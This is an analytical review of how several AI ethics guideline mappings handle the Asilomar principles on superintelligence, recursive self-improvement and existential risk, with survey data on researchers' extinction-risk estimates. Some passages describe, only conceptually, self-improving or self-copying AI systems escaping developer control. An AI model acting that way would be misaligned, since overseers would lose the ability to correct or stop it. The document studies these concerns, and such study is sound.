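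The longer-term principles are easiest to see under non-maleficence. Its heading in both articles ends with "capability caution", the title of principle 19. The 2018 article adds that Asilomar cites the need for "caution" around "upper limits on future AI capabilities". This is misleading, because principle 19 warns against assuming that such limits exist. A reader could easily take the paraphrase as advice to be careful with very capable systems. Floridi and Cowls cut the paraphrase in 2019 but kept the heading, without explaining "capability caution".

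Both articles also list the arms race and recursive self-improvement as dangers of misuse. The word "misuse" suits principle 18, which is about an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, although neither article mentions weapons in connection with it. It suits principle 22, on recursive self-improvement, less well, because a system that improves itself beyond its developers' control might do harm even if nobody misused it.

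Still, the 2019 article refers to three of the five longer-term principles, which is more than Jobin and colleagues did. It does not describe the kind of AI these principles are about, and neither it nor the 2018 article contains the words "superintelligence" or "existential".

### Do the five principles capture principles 19 to 23?

According to the 2019 article, the five principles "capture every one" of the 47. If this means that every principle fits under at least one of the five headings, the claim is almost certainly true but not very informative, because nearly any rule about AI is a way of doing good or avoiding harm. The 2018 article makes a stronger claim, that the five "capture the meaning" of each. A simple test of this is whether someone could follow the five principles, as defined in the framework, and still break one of the original 47.

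A ministry could follow the five principles by protecting privacy, sharing benefits, keeping humans in charge and explaining its systems. It would still violate principle 19, which concerns what people should assume about future AI, if it based its long-term plans on the firm assumption that AI will never match human experts. One could reply that a duty to avoid harm includes a duty not to be careless about what might cause it. That is a sensible extension of non-maleficence, but the paper does not make it.

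Under Principle 20, the care and resources devoted to advanced AI should be in proportion to a possible "profound change in the history of life on Earth". The principle could go under beneficence or non-maleficence, since the change might be good or bad. Neither heading includes the requirement about effort, so a government could endorse all five principles and spend almost nothing on preparing for advanced AI.

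Principle 21 clearly belongs under non-maleficence, since extinction would violate a duty to do no harm, but the framework loses the principle's ranking of risks. Principle 21 singles out "catastrophic or existential risks" and ties the effort spent on a risk to its expected impact. The framework has no rule for comparing harms of different sizes, and the harm it calls "of particular concern" is the infringement of privacy. The 2018 article says that powerful technologies bring "proportionate risks", but only in its discussion of opportunities, not as part of a principle.

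Principle 22 is best preserved, because the article names its subject, recursive self-improvement. However, the article calls this a threat and omits the "strict safety and control measures" that Asilomar demands. A developer would learn from Asilomar that such systems are permissible under strict control, but from the article only that they are dangerous. The principle also covers systems that copy themselves, which neither article mentions. It might have fit better under autonomy, because the decide-to-delegate model requires that people can take back any decision. They can do so with an autopilot, the article's own example, but might not be able to with a self-improving system.

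Beneficence and justice together cover the part of Principle 23 about "the benefit of all humanity", and a state that built superintelligence only for its own citizens would violate both. But Principle 23 also requires developers to build superintelligence only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals", and the five principles omit this requirement. A company could sincerely try to do good by its own standards and distribute the benefits to everyone without meeting it. The reason for the requirement is also lost, because the five principles apply to AI in general, and demanding wide agreement makes much more sense for a machine that far exceeds human ability than for a spam filter.

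### "Smart agency on tap"

Floridi and Cowls's definition of AI may help explain why they paid so little attention to superintelligence. They begin with the field's founding document, the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, which describes the aim as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. They stress that this does not make the machine intelligent. A dishwasher may clean plates as well as a person does, but it does not clean them in the same way or need intelligence to do so. To think otherwise, they write, "smacks of superstition". They therefore treat AI as "a reservoir of smart agency on tap", a ready supply of the ability to get things done.

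The definition is compatible with superintelligence, which is also usually defined by outcomes and actions. A machine could surpass people at research, persuasion and engineering without being intelligent in the paper's sense, just as the dishwasher surpasses them at washing plates. The risks in principles 21 and 22 would be the same whether or not the machine understood anything.

The metaphor is more limiting than the definition. Water on tap comes when someone wants it and stops when they turn it off. A reader who thinks of AI this way will naturally ask who controls the tap and who gets the water, which are questions about autonomy and justice. The reader is less likely to consider that the supply might not stop.

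Floridi had also expressed scepticism about superintelligence before the comparison. In a 2016 essay for the magazine Aeon, he argued that true AI was logically possible but utterly implausible, and that fears of an ultraintelligent machine distracted people from real problems. Someone with this view has little reason to give the subject its own heading, but that does not prove his view shaped the framework. AI4People had eleven other experts on its committee, and its article does mention recursive self-improvement.

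### The case for leaving out particulars

The best defence of the framework is that general principles are supposed to leave out particulars. Doctors apply the four principles of bioethics to organ transplants and epidemics, although the principles mention neither. A list that kept every special case would be as long as the 47 principles it was meant to replace. Floridi and Cowls describe their framework as an "architecture" within which others can develop laws, technical standards and best practices for specific sectors. On this view, recursive self-improvement belongs in those detailed rules and not in the five principles.

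This is a good answer to the complaint that none of the five principles is about superintelligence, and it applies equally to other subjects. Privacy, for example, has no principle of its own either, although the authors find it listed as one in five of the six sets.

The defence depends on the particulars coming back at a later stage, which can be checked against the 2018 article's 20 recommendations. These are the kind of detail that the principles were meant to support. They include a European oversight agency similar to the one for medicines, an AI ombudsperson, compulsory liability insurance for some products and an index of trustworthiness. The principles neighbouring privacy return in several recommendations on explanations, audits and redress. None of the 20 addresses systems that improve or copy themselves, or proposes any other special measure for AI beyond human ability.

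Some of them could help with such systems anyway. One calls for assessing which tasks people should not delegate to AI. The proposed agency would monitor products after release, as regulators do with drugs. Another recommendation calls for a "solidarity mechanism" to deal with severe risks, developed partly with the insurance industry. But insurance pays survivors after a loss, so it would not protect against the worst outcomes in principle 21, and monitoring after release may come too late for a system that is dangerous during development.

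AI4People had a narrower task than Asilomar. Its committee was writing for European policy makers who wanted proposals they could act on soon, so it understandably concentrated on courts, insurance and training and omitted the content of principles 19 to 23. Anyone who wanted that content had to go back to the Asilomar text.

### From AI4People to the EU and the OECD

Floridi and Cowls write that the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence "largely adopted" the framework. If anything, this understates how closely the group's draft followed it. The 52 experts published the draft on 18 December 2018, about three weeks after the AI4People article. It includes all five principles under the same names, credits AI4People with having "proposed and justified" them, and lists the six source documents, including Asilomar, in a footnote.

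The expert group wrote its own explanations under the headings. Explicability now extends to a company's business model, so that people know the intentions of those who develop and use a system. Non-maleficence covers discrimination, manipulation, ideological polarisation, and possibly harm to animals and the environment. It no longer includes the arms race or recursive self-improvement, the two dangers that AI4People took from Asilomar. The draft raises long-term concerns separately from the five principles.

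The final version differs more. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) dates it to 8 April 2019 and reports more than 500 comments on the draft. According to Access Now, a digital rights organisation, the final guidelines have four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The first three closely match AI4People's autonomy, non-maleficence and justice, and explicability is the principle AI4People had added. Beneficence, under which Floridi and Cowls had placed Asilomar's "common good", is no longer a separate principle, so "largely adopted" is accurate for this version.

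The claim about the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, is harder to assess. Floridi and Cowls write that the EU guidelines "influenced" the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI, which reached 42 countries. They cite an OECD announcement for the number of countries, but their only evidence of influence is their table, where the OECD text has a mark under all five principles. The marks show similarity, which could have other causes. With headings this broad, most statements on AI ethics from 2019 would probably get four or five marks whether or not their drafters had seen the EU guidelines.

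The same table shows all five principles in the AI4People and EU expert group documents. This is expected, because AI4People's principles are the framework itself and the expert group took its draft list from AI4People. Of the three later documents in the table, only the OECD's could have provided some independent support for the framework.

The authors disclose their roles in AI4People and Floridi's membership of the EU expert group. Floridi thus helped to write the framework, sat on the body that adopted it and co-wrote the article that reported the adoption. The expert group's decision is therefore better evidence that the framework was useful to policy makers and had a well-placed advocate than that separate experts had examined the 47 principles and arrived at the same five. Floridi also acknowledges funding from Facebook, Google and a British research council, but nothing in the articles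 suggests that the funders influenced the choice of principles.

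## Hagendorff's evaluation and its claim that no guideline discusses existential threats

Jobin and colleagues do not mention superintelligence, and Floridi and Cowls keep only traces of the longer-term principles. Thilo Hagendorff goes further in the October 2019 preprint of *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, writing that none of the guideline sets he examined discusses a malevolent AGI or existential threats from AI. Asilomar was one of those sets, and its principle 21 explicitly mentions existential risks, so it is unclear how he reached this conclusion.

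### How Hagendorff chose and marked the documents

Hagendorff's 21 guideline sets do not include documents that refer to one country only or guidelines specifically for robots.

Rules like these can create omissions. Hagendorff lists robot ethics among the subjects the guidelines neglect, but acknowledges that he deliberately left out the documents most likely to cover it. The rules cannot account for the supposed absence of AGI, because he kept both Asilomar and the OpenAI Charter, which is mainly about AGI.

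Hagendorff presents the results in a table that marks which issues each document covers. The table also gives each document's length, the kind of issuer and the number of issues marked. He marks an issue only if the document has at least a paragraph on it, except in documents that consist entirely of brief mentions.

The exception is sensible, since a short list of principles would otherwise score close to zero. But it makes the totals hard to compare, because Hagendorff would count one sentence on privacy in a one-page list but not in a hundred-page report.

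### Asilomar's twelve issues

Hagendorff classes Asilomar as "science" and marks it for 12 issues, compared with an average of 10.5 for documents from science and 9.1 for those from industry. Asilomar has only 646 words, or one issue for every 54 words. It could hardly have been marked for so many issues without the exception, because nearly all its principles are single sentences.

Privacy protection and human autonomy are two of the twelve. Several others are easy to guess because Hagendorff's names for the issues are close to Asilomar's wording. For example, "science-policy link" is the title of principle 3. The table below pairs ten issues he discusses with the closest Asilomar principles. It compares wording only and does not reproduce his marks.

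| Issue in Hagendorff's evaluation | Closest Asilomar principles |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 12, 13 |
| Human autonomy | 16 |
| Safety and cybersecurity | 6, and the question about hacking in 2 |
| Science-policy link | 3 |
| Future of employment | The question about automation in 2 |
| Human oversight | 8, 16 |
| Explainability | 7, 8 |
| Accountability | 9 |
| Common good | 14, 15, 23 |
| Military AI arms race | 18 |

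Principle 23 is the only longer-term principle in the table, and principles 14 and 15 would cover the common good without it. Asilomar could therefore match all ten issues without principles 19 to 23, so its high score does not show that Hagendorff took them into account.

### The claim against the text

Hagendorff's claim that no guideline discusses existential threats is wrong. Principle 21 of the Asilomar AI Principles mentions "existential risks", and principle 23 mentions superintelligence. The five longer-term principles contain about 120 words, nearly a fifth of the document by Hagendorff's count.

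The half of the claim about a "malevolent" AGI is harder to judge, because no Asilomar principle describes a machine with bad intentions. If malevolence means ill will, Hagendorff is right about Asilomar. But few people who worry about AGI expect ill will. As the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) explains, they worry about an unintended loss of control, in which a system does something dangerous while pursuing a goal that people gave it. Asilomar addresses that concern in principle 10, on value alignment, and principle 22.

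The claim comes from the preprint. The 2020 journal version covers 22 sets of guidelines instead of 21, so quoting the preprint's sentence as the published one could be inaccurate.

### Can the coding rule rescue the claim?

One could defend Hagendorff by noting that his threshold was at least a paragraph, and Principle 21 is a single sentence. On this view, the Asilomar Principles mention existential risk but do not discuss it.

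But the same threshold would remove most of Asilomar's other marks, leaving it with far fewer than twelve issues. Principle 16, the most obvious basis for the mark on human autonomy, has 16 words. Principle 12, on personal privacy, has 24, and principle 21 has 23. If brief mentions count in a document this short, existential risk should count too.

A better defence is that the rule and its exception apply only to the marks in the table. The passage on omissions is ordinary prose, where "discuss" could mean giving reasons or examining an issue at some length. Asilomar does neither for existential risk, but it does neither for privacy or autonomy either, and a reader who has just seen the table would expect the text after it to use the same standard.

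Hagendorff's conclusion also weakens this defence. It lists the danger of a malevolent AGI among aspects that "are not mentioned in the guidelines", and a single sentence about existential risk in any of them is enough to make that false. The conclusion is loosely worded in other places too. It lists the lack of diversity in the AI community as unmentioned, although Hagendorff writes elsewhere in the paper that guidelines "clearly demand" better gender diversity. He probably meant that the guidelines pay these subjects little attention, which would have been a reasonable thing to write about existential risk in most guideline sets of the time.

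The mistake matters more than the silence in the other two comparisons. Jobin and colleagues say nothing about superintelligence in the guidelines, so their readers may still go and look for it, but readers who trust the preprint will think there is nothing to find.

### His explanation, and the essay behind it

Hagendorff suggests that the supposed gap exists because people without technical experience in AI express this fear more often than experts do. He cites an essay on AI policy by Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington. The Irish Times' *Sorry Elon Musk machines will not win* (2017) quotes the relevant passage. Calo argues that nothing in the literature suggests AI could fully model the intelligence of even a "lower mammal". In his view, this is why claims of a coming AI apocalypse come "almost exclusively" from people with no formal training in the field, such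 as Elon Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

The explanation contains two separate claims, that outsiders voice the fear more often than experts and that few experts share it. The first could be true even if every expert were worried, because there are far more outsiders than experts. Only the second would explain why a set of guidelines written by experts leaves the subject out.

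Some technical experts did reject the fear at the time. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni complained that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* relied on surveys of AI researchers for its data on when human-level AI would arrive. He then ran his own survey and concluded that it refuted Bostrom. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Etzioni, objects that the book owed its influence to its explanation of the danger, which Etzioni had not addressed. The objection is fair, because a survey about when human-level AI will arrive is little evidence of how dangerous it would be.

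Some material in Hagendorff's paper also fits badly with his explanation. He refers to the "large number of leading AI researchers" who signed an open letter by the Future of Life Institute. To illustrate the shortage of women in AI, he describes a start-up run by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, which he says aims to create an AGI. That aim suggests that at least some experts thought AGI was possible, though it doesn't show that they feared it.

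He also cites Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which reports a short questionnaire sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, because some people worried about superintelligence while others dismissed it as science fiction. The respondents expected AI to reach a high, roughly human level, and then superintelligence less than 30 years later. A sceptic may distrust Bostrom's choice of experts, since he is one of the people Calo dismisses, but the survey was available to Hagendorff and its results were evidence against Calo's dismissal.

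### Who endorsed Asilomar

According to the Future of Life Institute, the Asilomar conference brought together leaders from academia and industry to find out whether the AI community had a shared vision. Each principle on the final list had the support of at least 90% of participants, so support for principle 21 extended well beyond a few worried outsiders. Hagendorff's own label for the document, "science", also supports this.

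The public signatures are weaker evidence. *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), a legislative resolution that reprints the principles, reports 1,797 signatures from AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 from others, which add up to the 5,720 on the Future of Life Institute's page. Researchers therefore make up 31% of the signatories. That is too large a share to fit Calo's "almost exclusively", but it is consistent with Hagendorff's weaker claim that outsiders speak up more often.

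A signature also covers all 23 principles. Someone may have signed mainly for privacy or the ban on an arms race, and Dan Weld signed while objecting to the emphasis on superhuman AI. The signatures show that well over a thousand researchers were willing to sign a document that treats existential risk as a serious concern, but not how likely any of them thought that risk was.

In 2023 a much shorter statement removed this ambiguity. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists among the signatories Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and Ian Goodfellow and Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the standard deep learning textbook. Geoffrey Hinton and scientists behind AlphaGo and the GPT models also signed,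 though no leader from Meta had. With these signatories, nobody could reasonably attribute the fear to a lack of formal training.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Famous signatories may not be typical of the field, so surveys are a better guide to it. The largest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the fourth round, which the group conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

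AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Publication at such a venue is a fairly strict test of technical experience, stricter than Calo's.

The researchers estimated the chance that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe" loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or higher and 26% put it at 25% or higher. These figures cover disempowerment as well as extinction.

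Forecasts also moved earlier. In the 2016 survey, respondents saw an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. But the answers depend heavily on wording. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098.

The response rate was only 10%, and researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues, and this could bias the results in the other direction. Nobody can check the estimates against past cases, either. They are still good evidence of what researchers believe, which is what Hagendorff's explanation is about.

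In a smaller, more recent survey, the online publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Only 3.9% thought that AGI could never be built. Of the respondents, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system, the subject of Asilomar's principle 22, would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% found it not plausible at all.

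With so few respondents, even a random sample would have a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it, but he may be describing the same survey.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed experts and found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. This is nearly the reverse of Hagendorff's explanation, in which knowledge reduces fear. But people who already worry have more reason to study AI safety, so the survey doesn't prove that learning about it makes people worry.

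### Experts on both sides in 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The same month, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times.

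International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Hinton told the BBC a 10% chance within a decade did not seem an unreasonable estimate. He added that nobody knows how to estimate it. According to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

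Hubinger and Christiano chose to work on safety, so their concern is not surprising. Coxon's warning is more telling because his job was to make models more capable.

Other experts remain unconvinced. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, collected partly from Wikipedia and a campaign group. The estimates range from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy. Both are computer scientists, so a lack of technical training can't explain the difference. The list also mixes different definitions of catastrophe, so the exact numbers are less meaningful than their spread.

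Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is unlikely, though not impossible, and that the AI community is far from agreeing that superintelligence is possible. This position is more defensible than Calo's in 2017 and is compatible with principle 19, which starts from the lack of consensus.

Some of the sceptics are outsiders themselves. Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy, thinks that fears of an all-powerful AI rest on a misunderstanding of both the technology and society's ability to shape it, according to a summary in The University Network's *Georgia Tech Scholar*. In 2017 Calo associated the fear with people outside the field. In a later article for the magazine Undark, he again rejected the existential threat, but this time he objected that the fear raises the status of "the people closest to AI" and suggests rules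 that would suit them. That objection would make little sense if insiders did not voice the fear.

Hagendorff's point about frequency holds up better. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll in which about two thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people attending a Harvard event on AI risk put the risk at 50.5% on average beforehand, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Attendees were probably more worried than the general public, and the two questions differed slightly. But the gap is large, so Hagendorff could still be right that outsiders express more fear, even though many experts share it.

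## Other mappings: keyword counts, eight themes and a review of 200 documents

Zeng and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences looked for AGI in guideline sets before Hagendorff did. In December 2018, they compared 27 sets on ten topics, one of which was AGI and superintelligence. They concluded that most of the sets did not cover that topic, which is a milder and more accurate finding than Hagendorff's.

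### A word search with ten topics

Zeng and colleagues sorted the 27 sets by issuer: 13 from academia, non-profits and non-governmental organisations, 4 from governments and 10 from industry. Asilomar comes first in the list, in the academic and non-profit group. Some placements are debatable. That group also contains the principles of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, while OpenAI is in the industry group, with a footnote that it identifies itself as a non-profit.

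The researchers chose keywords for each topic by hand. For the topic "AGI/ASI" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) they chose "AGI", "superintelligence" and "super intelligence". Documents can express the same idea in different words, so they extended each list with word2vec, a technique that represents a word as a list of numbers, called a vector, based on the words that tend to appear near it. Words that people use in similar contexts get similar vectors. Zeng and colleagues took vectors that Google had trained on news and measured the similarity of two words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

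cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths, so only their directions affect the similarity. Real word vectors have hundreds of numbers, but these examples use two. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) point in the same direction, so their similarity is 1. For (1, 2) and (2, 1) it is 4/5, or 0.8, and for (1, 2) and (2, −1) it is 0.

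This gave a ranked list of candidates for each keyword, which the researchers cut at the first word that obviously meant something else. "Fairness", for example, gained "fair", "fairer", "unfair" and "unfairness". Including opposites is not a problem, since a document that calls something unfair is still discussing fairness. The cut-off is a weakness, because one unrelated word near the top removes every good synonym below it. The technique may also have helped least with AGI, because newspapers rarely used such terms and a vector based on few examples is unreliable.

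The "topic coverage" of a guideline set is the percentage of the ten topics for which it contains at least one word from the extended list. A document therefore loses ten percentage points for never mentioning AGI, the same as for never mentioning privacy.

### What the search could find in Asilomar

If one applies the keyword lists to the full Asilomar text, every topic has at least one probable match.

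| Topic | Matching words in Asilomar | Asilomar principle |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity | "beneficial", "dignity" | 1, 11 |
| Collaboration | "cooperation" | 4 |
| Share | "shared" | 14, 15 |
| Fairness | "fair" | 2 |
| Transparency | "transparency" | 4, 7, 8 |
| Privacy | "privacy" | 12, 13 |
| Security | "secure", "hacked" | 6, 2 |
| Safety | "safety" | 5, 6, 22 |
| Accountability | "responsibility" | 9 |
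| AGI/ASI | "superintelligence" | 23 |

The matches for security depend on the software having added "secure" or "hacked" to the original keywords "security" and "hacks", which seems likely. Zeng and colleagues write that one guideline set covered all the major topics, but do not name it. Asilomar is a good candidate, though "one" may be a misprint for "none", since they stress in their abstract that no set is complete.

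The result depends on how much of each document the researchers searched. They extracted mostly the titles of principles and added explanatory text where a title was unclear. Asilomar's titles alone would match only six topics. AGI/ASI would not be among them, because none of the 23 titles contains the word "superintelligence". Principle 23 is titled "Common Good", which is a keyword for the topic of humanity.

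Even with the full text, the match depends on a single word in principle 23. "Existential" is not among the original keywords for any topic, so principle 21 would probably not register. Principle 22 would register under safety. The category can therefore detect mentions of superintelligence but not of existential risk, and it would miss a document that contained a warning about human extinction but not the word "AGI" or a close equivalent.

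The search also cannot distinguish support from dismissal. IBM's *Principles for the Cognitive Era*, one of the 27 sets, states that cognitive systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency". This is a definite position on advanced AI, close to the kind of strong assumption that Asilomar's principle 19 warns against, but the sentence contains none of the three keywords. The same opinion would have counted as coverage if IBM had written that superintelligence was impossible.

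Zeng and colleagues recognized that the same word can mean different things in different documents, and two of their examples come from Asilomar. "Race" refers to competition in Asilomar's "arms race" but to ethnicity in the principles of UNI Global Union, a federation of unions. Asilomar treats "self-improvement" in AI systems as a reason for caution, whereas the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence asks it of researchers. Zeng and colleagues also credit Asilomar with separating two reasons for transparency that other issuers tend to mix up: finding out why a system failed and checking a judicial decision. They had therefore read the text closely, including principle 22, whose main subject their keywords would not have picked up.

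### Which issuers mentioned AGI

In their text, Zeng and colleagues compare types of issuer mainly on other topics. They report that companies mention collaboration more and security and privacy less, and that governments mention security more and accountability less. The government group contains only four documents, two of them from the same Japanese ministry, so one unusual document could change the group's average considerably.

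The same caution would apply to any industry average for AGI. Zeng and colleagues recorded both whether a term appeared and how often, and the OpenAI Charter uses "AGI" throughout. With ten documents in the group, OpenAI alone could make industry look interested in the subject. SAP is the only company the researchers name in connection with AGI, and they think it may have missed the topic. They add that low coverage may reflect a choice of emphasis rather than a lack of thought.

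They still considered the gap serious enough to recommend that future principles include long-term planning for AGI and superintelligence, so that people can prepare for possible risks. Their other two recommendations are that academia and industry take safety more seriously, and that principles be "harmonious" and consider both humans and future AI as "cognitive living systems". The last recommendation clearly comes from the *Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles*, one of the 27 sets, which appears on the website of the researchers' own institute. That set covers eight of the ten topics, and the researchers do not discuss the connection. This doesn't affect the finding on AGI, which anyone can check against the documents.

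### Eight themes from 36 documents

*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020), published by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, compares 36 prominent documents, including the Asilomar principles. It identifies 47 individual principles and groups them under eight themes, which it calls a "normative core". Floridi and Cowls's total is also 47, but this is a coincidence, since the Harvard team's 47 are categories for sorting what the documents contain.

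*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024), a later and much larger review, reports that the Harvard team left out purely descriptive documents and those about a single application, such as facial recognition. The team kept its sample small partly so that readers could compare individual documents side by side in one chart. The review counts 13 government documents, 8 from companies, 7 from initiatives across several sectors, 5 from professional associations and non-governmental organisations, and 2 from intergovernmental bodies, which adds up to 35 rather than 36. The missing document is probably intergovernmental, because the review also reports that 67% of the intergovernmental documents refer to human rights, which is possible if there were three such documents but not if there were two.

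For each theme, the next table gives the share of documents reported by Corrêa and colleagues and the longer-term Asilomar principles that would fit most naturally. The principles in the last column are matched to themes by subject and are not taken from the Harvard team's coding.

| Theme | Share of the 36 documents | Longer-term principles that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and non-discrimination | 100% | Part of 23 |
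| Privacy | 97% | None |
| Accountability | 97% | None |
| Transparency and explainability | 94% | None |
| Safety and security | 81% | 21, 22 |
| Professional responsibility | 78% | 19, 20 |
| Human control of technology | 69% | 22 |
| Promotion of human values | 69% | 23 |

Most of the longer-term principles belong in the four least common themes, and the themes at the top of the ranking have almost nothing to do with them.

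None of the eight themes is about advanced AI. One of the 47 principles, consideration of long-term effects, comes closer. It falls under the theme of professional responsibility, and Asilomar's principle 20 fits it well. But a document could also get this label by asking developers to think about jobs or the environment in twenty years' time, so readers have to open the document to find out which long-term effects it covers.

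The 100% for fairness shows how broad a theme can be, since a theme made up of several principles is easier to match than any one of them. In the study by Jobin and colleagues, no principle appeared in every document. Asilomar has no principle on discrimination or biased data, so it was presumably counted under fairness because of shared benefit and shared prosperity (principles 14 and 15), or because of the words "cultural diversity" in principle 11.

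Fjeld and colleagues also point out such differences. China's 2018 white paper on AI standardisation describes how AI can obtain more information from people than they agreed to share. An Indian discussion paper from the same year calls for making the public aware enough to give real consent. Both address privacy, and Corrêa and colleagues use them to show how much two documents under one heading can differ. Yet Fjeld's team at Harvard also hoped to move a "fractured, global conversation" toward consensus. Broad themes serve that purpose well, but less so for a subject like superintelligence, on which the issuers had not begun to agree.

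### Two hundred documents and seventeen principles

Corrêa and colleagues, most of them at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil, thought earlier samples were too small. They argue that even if scholars had picked the most relevant documents, lesser-known ones might raise other issues. Their review, published in a journal in 2023, covers 200 documents from 37 countries. Seven are from Latin America, which earlier collections hardly covered, but 58 are from the United States.

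The review of 200 documents started from two existing collections: an inventory of 167 documents by the organisation AlgorithmWatch, and the online platform of Zeng and colleagues, which had grown to 90 documents. The researchers removed duplicates and then searched the web for more. They accepted texts on robotics, data ethics and software ethics, and included some legally binding rules as well as guidelines.

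The Future of Life Institute's Asilomar AI Principles are very probably among the 200 documents. They come first on the 2018 list on which one of the two collections is based, and the selection rules would not exclude them. In the article, Corrêa and colleagues mention them only in a footnote, as an example of what Jobin and colleagues had collected.

Ten researchers first divided the documents among themselves and coded them using a prepared list of principles. One team member then reviewed all 200, and the team discussed doubtful cases. This process makes the labels more consistent than if ten people had worked separately, but it also means that one person's reading habits affect the labels on every document.

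The review identified 17 principles. Transparency is the most common, and the top five also include reliability (which covers safety and security), fairness, privacy and accountability. Reliability appears in 78% of the documents, and six principles appear in more than half. The order depends on the type of issuer. Governments mention transparency most often (89.5%), companies reliability (87.5%) and civil society organisations fairness (88.2%).

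No principle is about AGI, superintelligence or existential risk, though three could accommodate the subject:

- "Human-centeredness/alignment" covers systems that match human values, so Asilomar's principle 10, on value alignment, finally has a heading that names its subject. Corrêa and colleagues admit that issuers often use this principle as a "catch-all" for anything people value.
- "Sustainability" is a form of justice between generations, in which the well-being of future people counts. Extinction would be the most complete violation of it. The examples in the definition, however, are environmental costs and non-human life.
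- "Reliability/safety/security/trustworthiness" would take in the control measures of principle 22, along with ordinary software testing.

The rules for new categories made a separate principle for existential risk unlikely. During the second phase, the team added a principle only if it appeared more than ten times and could not fit under an existing heading without changing that heading's definition. The first condition is reasonable for a study of common ground. The second made it harder to add existential risk, because "beneficence/non-maleficence" was on the list from the start and could cover warnings about extinction however often they appeared.

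### The label for long-term concerns

Corrêa and colleagues also gave each document one of three labels for "impact scope", meaning the dangers that motivated it. Their definition of long-term problems, one of the three labels, includes misaligned AGI, superintelligent AI and AI-related existential risks as examples. None of the other mappings discussed so far has a label that names existential risk.

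The shares, rounded to whole numbers, are 47%, 52% and 2%. Elsewhere in the article the last figure is 1.5%, or three documents. If that is exact, the most likely numbers are these:

| Label | Examples in the definition | Share | Probable number of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | Discrimination, opacity, privacy, legal accountability | 47% | 94 |
| Short-term and long-term | Interference in democracy, autonomous weapons, existential risks, jobs, education | 52% | 103 |
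| Long-term | Sentient AI, misaligned AGI, superintelligence, existential risks | 2% | 3 |

Academic institutions issued 66% of the long-term documents and non-profits 33%, which supports a total of three documents, two from academic institutions and one from a non-profit. Three documents are too few to show which institutions think about the long term, although Corrêa and colleagues present the percentages as a sign of this.

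The review of 200 documents cites the 1.5% figure as evidence of "seemingly low attention" to long-term impacts. This misreads the review's own label, which covers only the three documents that deal mainly with long-term problems. Another 103 deal with both short-term and long-term problems, so by the review's own coding more than half of the documents cover problems beyond those of current AI.

It would be just as wrong to conclude that half of the documents discuss existential risk. The mixed label does not distinguish extinction from the need to update school systems, so it would apply both to a document on retraining workers and to one split evenly between privacy and AGI. Settling the question would require a count of how many of the 200 documents mention existential risk at all, which neither label provides.

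Asilomar belongs in the mixed group under these definitions, because it covers privacy and judicial decisions as well as superintelligence. The 1.5% includes only documents that leave out such everyday concerns, so adding principles on superintelligence to a document that covers everyday concerns does not raise the figure, however strong the wording.

The labels also mix up how soon a danger might arrive with how bad it would be. Corrêa and colleagues define long-term problems as those posed by technology that does not exist yet, and call the risks hypothetical "or, at best, uncertain". Principle 21 gives no date. Someone who expects dangerous self-improving systems within five years would call existential risk a short-term problem, and would have no suitable label for a document that said so. Asilomar's drafters invited the same confusion with the heading "Longer-term Issues".

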